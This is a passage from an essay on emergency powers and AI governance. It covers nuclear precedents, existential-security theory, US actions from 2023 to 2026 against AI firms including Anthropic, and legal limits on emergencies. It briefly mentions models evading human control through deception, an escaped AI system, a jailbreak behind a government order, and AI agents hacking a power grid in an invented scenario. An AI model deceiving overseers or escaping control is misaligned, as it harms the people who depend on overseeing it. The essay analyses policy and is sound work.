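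The word "monarchy" simplifies the history a little. President Truman took control of the bomb after Nagasaki partly to keep the decision away from the generals, so sole authority began as a form of civilian control. Presidents didn't always hold that authority alone, either. Bostrom cites a claim by the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch passed several ranks down the chain of command. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 is a better example of what can go wrong with concentrated control, because the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

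The evidence on secrecy mostly supports Cremer and Kemp. A 1946 US law made all information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone outside the government. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but Bostrom reports that the Soviet project would have taken only a year or two longer without them.

The case for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons applies poorly to AI. Missiles take about half an hour to arrive, which leaves no time for a debate in Congress. Most decisions about AI, such as whether to license a training run, can be made over weeks or months. An escaped system might require a response within hours, but officials would then need the power to switch computers off. Using that power wrongly would lose companies money and might deprive hospitals of a service they depend on, which can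 be serious but is far less harmful than a nuclear war. A closer parallel to launch authority would be one person controlling a superintelligent system, and a president could gain that control by building one, with or without an emergency.

The case for secrecy carries over better from nuclear weapons to AI. A government has good reason to protect a dangerous model from thieves, perhaps more than it had to protect bomb designs. A thief needs only enough computers to run a stolen model, whereas building a bomb from a stolen design still takes uranium. But if the government also classifies the evidence that the model is dangerous, outside scientists can't check whether the danger justifies the measures. Citizens would then have to trust officials about a threat that experts already disagree on.

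The origin of the atomic bomb is another warning for people who sound the alarm about AI. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt because they feared what nuclear fission could do. The government eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists later wanted international control, but by then they had little say. Szilard asked for a demonstration over an unpopulated area, but the air force bombed two cities. A government that believes AI could destroy the world may likewise decide to own the most powerful AI instead of stopping its development.

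The nuclear precedent alone can't show how governments would treat AI. Rivalry with the Soviet Union would have made America more secretive even without nuclear weapons, and elections and courts continued during the Cold War. But the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike has lasted for about eighty years without the yearly renewal that a declared national emergency needs. A power over AI that a government presents as normal defence policy could last just as long.

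### Existential security

If protecting one nation encourages it to build dangerous weapons, perhaps governments should try to protect everybody. In *Existential Security* (2020), the late international relations scholar Nathan Sears proposed a framework for doing this. He was concerned with human-made threats that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. These included artificial general intelligence, according to Global Policy's tribute to him, *Nathan Sears*.

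Governments already think about security in two ways. *National security* protects the state, and *human security* protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thought both had serious limitations against threats to the whole species, and that national security could make those threats worse. *Existential security* would protect humankind as a whole.

He based the idea on the Copenhagen School's account of securitisation, but turned that description into advice to identify the threats to humanity's survival and then the exceptional measures needed to meet them. Hobson and Corry welcome his attempt to say clearly what security would mean for a species, which others in the field had left vague, but they have three doubts.

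People who spoke for humanity or civilisation in the past often left out those they called savages. Even when "humanity" includes everyone, the word can obscure the fact that some people create the danger and others are more exposed to it. Suppose the countries with the most advanced AI write a worldwide AI ban for the good of the species, but exempt their own laboratories so that they can enforce it. People in poorer countries would be among those the treaty is meant to protect, but they would have no vote on the exemption.

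*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, takes this objection further. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through many of the hardships other people dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. To them, a warning that the world may end for the first time can sound as though their losses didn't count.

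Corry distinguishes threats, such as attacks, from risks, which are only conditions for harm. He and Hobson fear that governments will treat risks as though they were threats. Bostrom's example of jailing people on a 1% suspicion shows how this could affect an individual, since the police have only an estimate of what he might do but lock him up as if he had started doing it. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide how to act on such uncertainty. Whoever sets the threshold at 1% rather than 10% has a great deal of power, and the science doesn't determine which number to choose.

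Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever people are trying to protect. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic developed alongside states, which have sovereign governments and rivals and tend to divide the world into "us" and "them". Applying it to the planet could bring in the assumption that somebody must govern the planet as a state governs its territory. They also warn that a global security elite might act within the existing hierarchy of countries and present its own interests as humanity's.

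This last doubt is the strongest, but it applies to a security approach, not to every attempt to protect the species. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, protects everyone on Earth. Countries negotiated it in the usual way, and it needed no exceptional powers. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons and looks to a "common security" arrangement between great powers, in which rivals try to become safer together instead of at each other's expense. That would avoid a world state, though countries outside the arrangement might still object that they weren't consulted.

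### Permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe

People who put extinction first have a good reply to these fears. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a government that created an inescapable tyranny to stop dangerous AI would have defeated its own purpose. Bostrom also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

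The reply is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. The devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis can fall well short of extinction, while a permanent tyranny might be as bad as extinction. On his 2013 estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future lives, losing 1.2 billion people for certain is only as bad as about a one-in-eight-million chance of losing the whole future. Someone who trusted these sums would therefore refuse a worldwide surveillance system that was sure to save those 1.2 billion people if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was higher than one in eight million. Nobody could show that the chance was that low. The result changes, however, if the deaths might themselves lead to a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

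AI also makes permanent tyranny easier to imagine. Past tyrannies ended because the dictator died, soldiers refused to shoot or a foreign army invaded. Bostrom mentions the possibility of a centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress all resistance. A world government with such a force would have no disloyal soldiers or foreign enemies, and when a dictator died, his successor could take over the machines.

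However, when a measure reduces the risk of extinction itself, the reply only adds another risk to weigh against that benefit. Suppose a global monitoring agency would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. A 2% chance of the agency becoming a permanent tyranny would raise the overall risk of existential catastrophe, but with a 0.5% chance the overall risk would still fall, and the reply would support creating the agency. There is no historical example of a permanent world tyranny on which to base an estimate of that chance.

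A long injustice that eventually ends is a harder case for the reply. Suppose a world authority imprisoned ten million people without trial for forty years and then fell. Someone jailed at 25 would be 65 when released, but the imprisonment would not count as an existential catastrophe because humanity would still have its future. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes a 2002 essay in which Bostrom described even the worst wars and epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", although he called them tragic for the people affected. He also classed the genocide of a single people as a local disaster.

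The chapter treats this as callous, but Bostrom was sorting disasters by their effect on humanity's survival and prospects. A person can accept his categories and still think genocide is among the worst crimes. However, a category designed to exclude such crimes can't be the basis for forbidding them. The objection to holding ten million people without trial has to come from what the authority owes each prisoner, which doesn't depend on whether humanity recovers.

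People who suspend ordinary law in an emergency can't be sure at the start whether the suspension will be temporary. The American emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979, but each renewal covers only a year, so every president who renewed it could honestly call it temporary. The people who run an exceptional system are also poorly placed to judge whether it has become a tyranny, because they would lose power if it had.

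People may not agree on what counts as a dystopia. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. They object that people can't protect that potential from dystopia before deciding which futures are worth having. Ord lists a world that has completely renounced technological progress among the dystopias people might wrongly choose, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

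Suppose every country held a free vote and chose never to build superintelligence. Most people would consider that decision democratic, but an official who believed that humanity could not reach its full potential without superintelligence might see it as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and conclude that he had to overrule the voters to prevent that loss.

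## Exceptional powers already used in AI policy

No American president has declared an emergency over AI extinction risk, so nobody can test the suspension charge directly. But between 2023 and 2026 two administrations used unusual legal powers on AI companies, or on other people for the sake of AI. If the fear of extinction loosens legal limits, as critics expect, early signs should appear in these cases.

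Most of these powers, like those in the Patriot Act, did not depend on a declared emergency. They were permanent and let an official skip a normal step by citing national defence or security. The table also includes the Genesis Mission, which was described in the language of war but used no unusual power.

| Case | Legal basis | Ordinary rule displaced | Who could contest it | Position in late 2026 |
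|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in Biden's AI order, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Congress decides what companies must report | The companies, in court | Revoked in January 2025 |
| National energy emergency, 2025 | National Emergencies Act | Full environmental review of energy projects | States, in court; Congress, by vote | Renewable every year; the Senate refused to end it |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | The president's normal authority over agencies | None | Congress, through the budget | Depends on funding from Congress |
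| Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Two procurement laws | A chance to respond before exclusion | Anthropic, in two courts | One designation struck down, the other in force |
| Order on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Export controls | Written reasons and a chance to reply | Anthropic, with limited access to the courts | A newer version has been on sale since September |

### Reports on the largest models

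Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Act's milder power to collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The order required companies training the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests.

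The order named three dangers: models that help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, models that carry out powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The third is close to what people who fear extinction worry about. Opponents complained that Biden was stretching a defence law to regulate research Congress had never voted on. They had a point about Congress, but the companies only had to file reports, and no major developer sued. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting.

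One part of the order did rely on a national emergency, which President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Biden used it to seek reports on foreigners who rented American cloud computers to train large models, but the Commerce Department had proposed the reporting rule and not finalized it when he left office. The 2018 election emergency was also later used for measures against a danger other than the one it was declared to address.

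### Electricity and the Manhattan Project

Trump declared a national energy emergency on the day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. He cited high prices, a weak grid and hostile foreign actors, and predicted that demand from new technology would worsen these problems. The next day, at the launch of Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI, he promised to use emergency declarations to get it built. In April 2025 he issued an order that explicitly attributed part of the surge in electricity demand to AI data centres.

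The Interior Department then shortened environmental reviews from about two years to roughly 28 days. The Energy Department used a separate emergency authority from the 1930s to keep power plants open, starting with a Michigan coal plant eight days before its planned retirement. The plant's owner put the net cost of the first five weeks at $29 million, which electricity customers across the region would have to pay. Each order lasted at most 90 days, but the department kept issuing new ones.

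In February 2025 the Senate voted 52–47 against ending Trump's energy emergency. Fifteen states sued in May, arguing that there was no emergency because American energy production was at a record high. The declaration's definition of energy left out wind and solar power. An official who feared blackouts would probably accept electricity from any source, so the omission suggests that Trump was using the emergency to favour fuels he already preferred.

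Extinction risk played no part in this. Many people who fear it want fewer data centres, and Sanders asked for a moratorium on them.

The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 directed the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for AI research. It described a race for "global technology dominance" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Unlike the Manhattan Project, which spent huge sums without the knowledge of most members of Congress, the Genesis Mission was public from the start, and its order made the work depend on funding from Congress. Someone judging by wording alone would worry about Genesis but overlook the action on the coal plant.

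### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

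On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened that if it refused, he would either name it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

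The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might tamper with its systems. Congress passed the first, section 3252, after concerns in 2010 about attacks through a global supply chain. It requires the secretary to consult other officials, explain in writing why no milder measure would be enough, and notify Congress, but it doesn't require a hearing before a supplier is excluded.

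Hegseth's justification was a four-page memo, written after he and Trump had announced the decision. The record didn't show which milder measures anyone had considered. Its author warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the government stopped defending this claim in court, because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it. The day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

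In August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found no urgency that could excuse acting before the company could respond. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear the company's answer to its worries about future models. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors.

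A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that two of the three judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. They wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

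This ruling relied much more on urgency. Hegseth had found an "urgent national security interest", and the judges accepted that Anthropic could respond afterwards. They noted that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In April, the court had already refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war.

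The war was real, and a commander has good reason to distrust software that might refuse an instruction. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, while agreeing with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to hear from its maker before acting.

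The Pentagon could also have ended its contract with Anthropic in the usual way, and Lin accepted that it may choose its own suppliers. Instead, it turned to a "rarely used" law (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). Ending the contract would have removed any danger from Claude's refusals on the battlefield, but it would not have barred other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The appeals court thought a complete break was reasonable because checking systems one by one would be slow and costly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

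Lin's permanent injunction still stands, but so do the restrictions under section 4713 (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

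Critics of emergency framing are therefore right that officials will use urgency to avoid a safeguard in AI policy. Contractors who read Hegseth's ban faced an order with no basis in law for several weeks, until Lin first blocked it. But the danger officials cited was a supplier that put limits on the military. The company they targeted was known for warning about AI, and one of the limits it defended was a ban on mass surveillance.

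### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day to make sure it complied.

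The government used its export control powers, which can apply inside the country because American law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. After the main export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force through a declared emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. If Commerce relied on the 2018 law, Anthropic was unlikely to get a quick court ruling, because Congress exempted decisions under that law from most ordinary judicial review.

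The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, which could help people find flaws in software. It said that the flaws were minor and that rival models could find them too. Anthropic was not neutral, since the government had just restricted its product, but outsiders had no official reasons to compare with its account. Critics describe this problem when they say that few people can verify the danger.

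Of the actions taken under Trump, this one came closest to preventing a catastrophe. But the worry was apparently cyberattacks, and the order treated people differently by nationality, though an American can misuse a jailbreak just as easily. Anthropic's paying American customers also lost access. These customers could complain more effectively than a foreign engineer, and the company had a strong commercial reason to get the restriction lifted.

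### Extinction, rivalry or supply

These measures had different stated purposes. Biden's reporting duties were meant to prevent catastrophe, and the order on Fable 5 had a narrower version of the same aim. The Genesis Mission was meant to win a technological race, mainly with China. The designation of Anthropic was meant to secure the military's supply of AI on the military's terms. The energy emergency was meant to secure the supply of electricity, which Trump wanted partly to win the same technological race.

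Extinction risk therefore played very little part in justifying these cases, and military need and rivalry played a much larger one. Biden's order came closest to relying on extinction risk, but it imposed the lightest burden of the four exceptional measures and lasted less than fifteen months. Five cases from one country can't show what a government that feared extinction would do, but they are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings are already the usual excuse for exceptional power over AI.

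Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for similar differences in language. They collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, tagged passages by subject with 30 labels such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which labels appeared together. Like Corry, they separated threat language, which is used to call for urgent action against an enemy, from risk language, which is used to support precautions such as monitoring and safety margins.

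Government texts used the language of both risk and threat. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. Biden's order mostly used the language of risk. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as a matter of normal politics and did not discuss security. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to all humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than identifying threats.

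Their counts support the distinction better than they support this conclusion, because the study examined what people wrote, not which policies lasted. Biden's order, their clearest example of risk language, had been revoked before they published. The order also combined calm language with an unusual power, since its reporting duties rested on a law written for the Korean War. The texts date from before Trump's second term, and the press sample came only from CNN and the New York Times. Still, the passages about regulation almost never mention adversaries, which suggests that officials who want inspections and standards have little need to invoke an enemy.

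### When rivals take over the warning

A warning on behalf of humanity can also turn into a policy for beating another country. Nathan Sears, who proposed the idea of existential security, studied this in his 2023 doctoral thesis by examining ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to everyone. The dangers included nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI.

In each case, the view that the danger threatened humanity and states should restrain themselves together competed with the view that a rival threatened the nation and the nation must stay ahead. Sears found that when the second view prevailed, the great powers failed to agree that humanity was in danger, and their efforts to protect themselves often made the danger worse. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted inspections in place before it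 gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and both countries built thousands of nuclear weapons.

Sears counted the ozone hole as a success and several other cases, including biological weapons, as at least partial successes. The partial successes need some caution, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because leaders may use the language of national security when they already expect cooperation to fail, in which case the rivalry explains both the language and the failure. The ozone treaty was also easier because companies could replace the harmful chemicals and no country expected to win a war with them.

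Gideon Futerman used this finding against "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay predicts that superintelligence may arrive within the decade and that the American government will take charge of building it. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". He finds that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to AI endangering the human species, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. He concludes that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the dangerous contest he claims only to predict.

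Aschenbrenner argues that a clear American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. This could work if the United States were willing to give up some of its lead to proceed cautiously. Futerman doubts that it would be, because officials who believe that national survival depends on being first will find it very hard to slow down, even if no competitor is close. His doubt is reasonable, though word counts can't prove it, and the influence of Aschenbrenner's essay on American policy is hard to measure. The Genesis order also refers to a race, but a president could easily think of competing with China without the essay.

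Critics of emergency framing can't simply adopt Futerman's argument, however. He objects to treating AI as an emergency for one nation, but thinks treating it as an emergency for humanity, if it worked, would probably be safer than leaving it to normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather bring AI into normal politics. Both sides can accept what Sears found, but they disagree about whether ordinary lawmaking can restrain companies and rival states in time.

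### Whether safety advocates are responsible

People who warn about extinction can reply that they aren't responsible for powers that officials justified by the need for speed. They didn't ask for the coal plant to stay open or for the Pentagon to blacklist a company that refused to help with mass surveillance, and many of them wanted the opposite. It would be unfair to blame a doctor who warns of an epidemic because a minister used the word "epidemic" to close an opposition newspaper, and in most of these cases the officials didn't use the word "extinction" at all.

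The reply works less well for the people who run AI companies. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as head of OpenAI, and in January 2025 he stood beside Trump at the launch of Stargate, where the president promised emergency declarations to help build it. Altman had not asked for those powers in the name of safety, but his company stood to gain from them. The reply also works less well for Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and wrote at length about losing control of AI, but also urged the government to treat the technology as a contest America must win.

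Opponents can also use a warning against the person who gives it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November 2026 a Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. A company that calls its technology dangerous should expect officials to claim the right to control it. But this isn't a reason to keep quiet, because any honest warning about a dangerous product would invite the same response.

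Advocates are responsible for the powers they request, including foreseeable misuse by officials. Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, the company repeated this, but said that such a power should come from a statute and follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position is consistent, and it gives critics a specific standard to hold the company to. A campaigner who demands that the government stop dangerous models "by any means necessary" would have much less ground to object if the government did so by sending an unexplained letter.

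## Limits on emergency powers and how they would apply to AI

The main reply to the suspension charge is that a legislature can limit emergency powers in advance by deciding who may declare an emergency, what the government may then do, and when it has to stop. Rome did this more than two thousand years ago, and lawyers have since worked out more careful versions. These limits are much better suited to an AI system that has just broken into something than to a risk of extinction that may last for decades.

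### The Roman dictator

When the Roman Republic was in danger, the Senate could advise the consuls, the two heads of government elected each year, to appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself and had to hand his command to someone else, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real.

A Roman dictator took office for a stated task, usually to fight a war or put down a revolt, though some only had to hold an election. He had the power of life and death, but he relied on the Senate for money and had no authority to launch an offensive war. Custom required him to resign once he finished the task. In any case, his term ended after six months, and nobody could renew it.

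Rome appointed about ninety dictators over roughly three centuries. According to the ancient histories, which are partly legend for the early years, dictators respected the six-month limit. The office fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC with an army behind him and no time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The limit worked among aristocrats who shared the offices and watched one another, but it could not restrain a general whose soldiers were loyal to him personally.

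Modern governments have kept the time limits on emergency powers but mostly dropped the rule against granting those powers to oneself. An American president, for example, gains extra powers by declaring an emergency.

### Ackerman's rising votes

In 2004, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman drew inspiration from Rome when he proposed an "emergency constitution" for an age of terrorism. His plan keeps the president or prime minister in charge instead of appointing a temporary dictator, because he thought it would be foolish to replace an experienced leader at the worst moment. Each vote to continue the emergency requires a larger majority than the last.

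The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is sitting, or for two weeks at most if the legislature must first convene. The table shows what happens next in a legislature of 100 members, assuming everyone votes.

| Stage | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Next two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Two months after that | 60 | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70 | 31 |
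| Every later renewal | 80 | 21 |

A president can't avoid this by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. A new emergency needs as many votes as the old one did when it ended, and the requirement falls by one step every two months.

Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the right to chair them. The government would have to show these committees all its documents immediately. It would also have to pay innocent people for the time they spent in detention.

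He designed all this for attacks that kill many people but leave the government standing. After such an attack, he argues, politicians want to look effective and may destroy civil liberties for good, so the long-run danger is a government that is too strong. But when the existence of the political order is threatened, he says, worrying about liberty in twenty years can seem a luxury. AI could produce either kind of threat. His plan fits a blackout caused by AI agents quite well, but people who fear extinction can fairly object that 21 legislators should not be able to end a measure that is keeping everyone alive.

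Civil libertarians disliked the plan for the opposite reason. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, it would let officials round up thousands of suspects without showing a court any evidence, while leaving them free to use other legal powers. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) also opposed the plan in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, though they called it brave. Laurence Tribe later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which is consistent with his earlier position because the statement asks for no exceptional powers.

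### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Ackerman would limit emergencies mainly by making them hard to prolong. Human rights law also limits what a government may do from the start of an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, allows *derogation*, a lawful and temporary departure from a human-rights obligation. A government may derogate only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and must proclaim it officially. It may do only what the situation strictly requires. Its measures must respect its other duties under international law and must not discriminate solely on the basis of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

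That list omits nationality, so the clause gives little help to foreigners, who suffered much of the harm from American sanctions and from the detentions after September 2001. The order on Claude Fable 5 also singled out foreigners.

Governments may not derogate from some rights, even in an emergency. They may never take life arbitrarily, torture people, hold them in slavery, jail them for failing to fulfil a contract, punish them under retroactive criminal laws, deny that they are persons before the law, or take away their freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The rights to privacy, free movement, free expression and assembly lack this protection, and these are the rights an AI emergency would be most likely to affect.

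The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), drafted by experts who met in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984, sets out how governments should apply these rules. It is not binding, but it is much more detailed than the treaty. To count as a threat to the life of the nation, a danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights. Economic trouble is not enough. A government may not derogate if ordinary restrictions would deal with the threat, and courts need not accept its claim that those restrictions are inadequate.

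The Siracusa Principles also limit how far a government may restrict some rights. Officials may detain people during an emergency, but never indefinitely, and they may not hold anyone in isolation for more than a few days. When the emergency ends, the government must restore every right in full and compensate people who suffered injustice.

Two of these rules are hard to reconcile with existential-first priority. A government may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger", which is what many forecasts of superintelligence amount to. The protected rights also hold even when a government says it is preserving the life of the nation, so survival does not have lexical priority over them. An advocate could correctly answer that extinction would violate everyone's right to life, which governments have a duty to protect. But that duty doesn't permit torture, just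 as the duty to catch murderers doesn't permit it.

Enforcement is weak, and the two countries that lead in AI would face little more than criticism for breaking these rules. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, the Senate declared that American courts could not apply it directly. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it.

### Breaking the law and owning up

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that lawyers can keep emergencies separate from normal life, and argues that exceptional laws tend to merge with ordinary ones. He also thinks it naive to insist that ordinary law is always enough. Under his "Extra-Legal Measures" model, officials who believe the public is in grave danger may break the law if they admit it openly. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the officials' actions or hold them responsible.

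Suppose an energy minister has no legal power to cut off a data centre, but believes that a dangerous AI system is spreading from it. She orders engineers to cut the cable and announces that evening that she has broken the law. The legislature can then protect her from being sued or let the owner sue her. She can't know which it will choose, and Gross relies on this uncertainty to make officials hesitate. His model also gives her successor no new statutory power.

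Gross's model only works if the minister tells the truth and the public can judge what she did. If she shuts down the data centre and nothing else happens, voters may never learn whether she saved a city or ruined a business by mistake. They may also forgive her too easily if the people she harmed are unpopular. Gross leaves for later work the question of when breaking the law would be appropriate, and he writes only about violent crises, so it is unclear whether he would include an AI accident. His model makes sense as a last resort for a case the law failed to foresee, but it would be a poor plan for dangers that people have already identified.

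### From Covid-19 to AI emergencies

Recent American proposals for AI emergencies grew out of a dispute over governors' powers in the pandemic. Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) reports that Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer barred shops from selling anything but what people needed for safety, sanitation and the basic running of their homes. A 1976 law required the legislature's consent to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When the legislature refused in April 2020, she relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit.

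The Michigan Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law that October. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the restrictions under public health law instead.

Pennsylvania's governor vetoed the legislature's attempts to end his emergency declaration. Legislators then proposed a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in May 2021. Under the amendment, an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

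In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) counts sixteen states, with about 43% of the American population, that shifted emergency power away from their governors. He considers most of these changes mistakes. He imagines tornadoes flattening towns in Kentucky, where a governor's emergency orders now expire after thirty days unless the part-time legislature returns to extend them. In his scenario, recovery and federal aid stall if it doesn't.

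Schwab used to be Pennsylvania's general counsel, so he is defending an office he once advised. But his alternatives would still keep governors under supervision. The legislature would meet automatically in an emergency, governors would have to report more, and legislators could change one order without ending the whole emergency. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, suggests a fast-track vote on emergency measures, modelled on a federal law that lets Congress quickly reject an agency's regulation. A fast vote would help in Kentucky, where the problem is that legislators fail to decide.

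The Cato Institute applied these lessons to AI in October 2026. It wants states to set the rules before an AI emergency, because states that changed their laws after using Covid powers did so in the middle of a partisan fight. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any harmful human act, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato promises four reforms but lists three:

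- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety, or a laboratory's own unchecked warning, would not be enough.
- **Ratification.** The emergency would lapse within a short time, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.
- **Limits on length and scope.** Each emergency would have a fixed term, and each renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

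The Civitas Institute argues that existing emergency laws give the president no authority to make companies submit AI models for vetting before release. If that is right, a president who wants this power has to ask Congress for it.

Britain already has a general emergency law that would cover many AI incidents. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 applies to serious disruption of energy supplies and communications, among other things. Ministers can make emergency regulations at once, but these lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even if approved, they expire after thirty days, though ministers can then make new ones. Ministers can use the regulations to confiscate property without compensation, but not to ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. During the pandemic, however, ministers instead used public health legislation with weaker parliamentary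 checks. A cyber security bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would also bring data centres under regulation and let ministers give binding directions to the companies it covers when national security requires it.

### A blackout, from declaration to expiry

An invented example shows how these limits would work together. One January night, AI agents break into the software that controls a regional power grid, and two million people lose heat and light. The state has a single legislative chamber of 100 members and has adopted Cato's reforms, Ackerman's rising vote thresholds and Schwab's automatic sessions.

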